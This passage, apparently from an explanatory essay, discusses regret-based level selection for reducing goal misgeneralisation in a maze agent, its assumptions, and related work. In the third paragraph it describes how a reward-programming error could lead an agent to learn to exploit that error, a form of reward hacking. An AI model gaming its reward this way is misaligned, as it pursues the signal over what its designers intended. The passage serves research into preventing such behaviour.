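A designer who doesn't know about the correlated cue won't know to move the cheese away from the corner in 10% of levels. Regret-based methods are attractive here because they don't require the designer to identify the cue, only a way to detect when the agent is getting less reward than it could.

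Regret-based methods do need access to levels that separate the cues, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption. They argue that simulators and learned models of the world can already generate a very wide range of situations. The designer then has the somewhat easier task of letting as many features vary as possible, without knowing which of them matter. But it is still easy to leave out a feature that matters. The standard editor in the corner maze changed the walls and the starting square, but no number of these edits would have separated the cheese from the corner.

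The other assumption is that the reward is right in the levels that separate the cues. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, because designers rarely had them in mind. If a programming error gives a large reward for something useless in a few unusual levels, an agent that ignores that reward has high exact regret there. Selecting levels by regret would then replay those levels until the agent learned to exploit the error.

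One possible response is to treat the reward itself as uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) constructs a worst-case reward during training and updates the policy against it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope for methods that encourage safe behaviour in rare levels without assuming the reward there is correct.

If the cues coincide in every level available before deployment, choosing levels by regret can't help, because an agent that follows the correlated cue has no regret in any of them. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues then applies. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Tu Trinh and co-workers, in which the agent detects unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert what to do, at a penalty.
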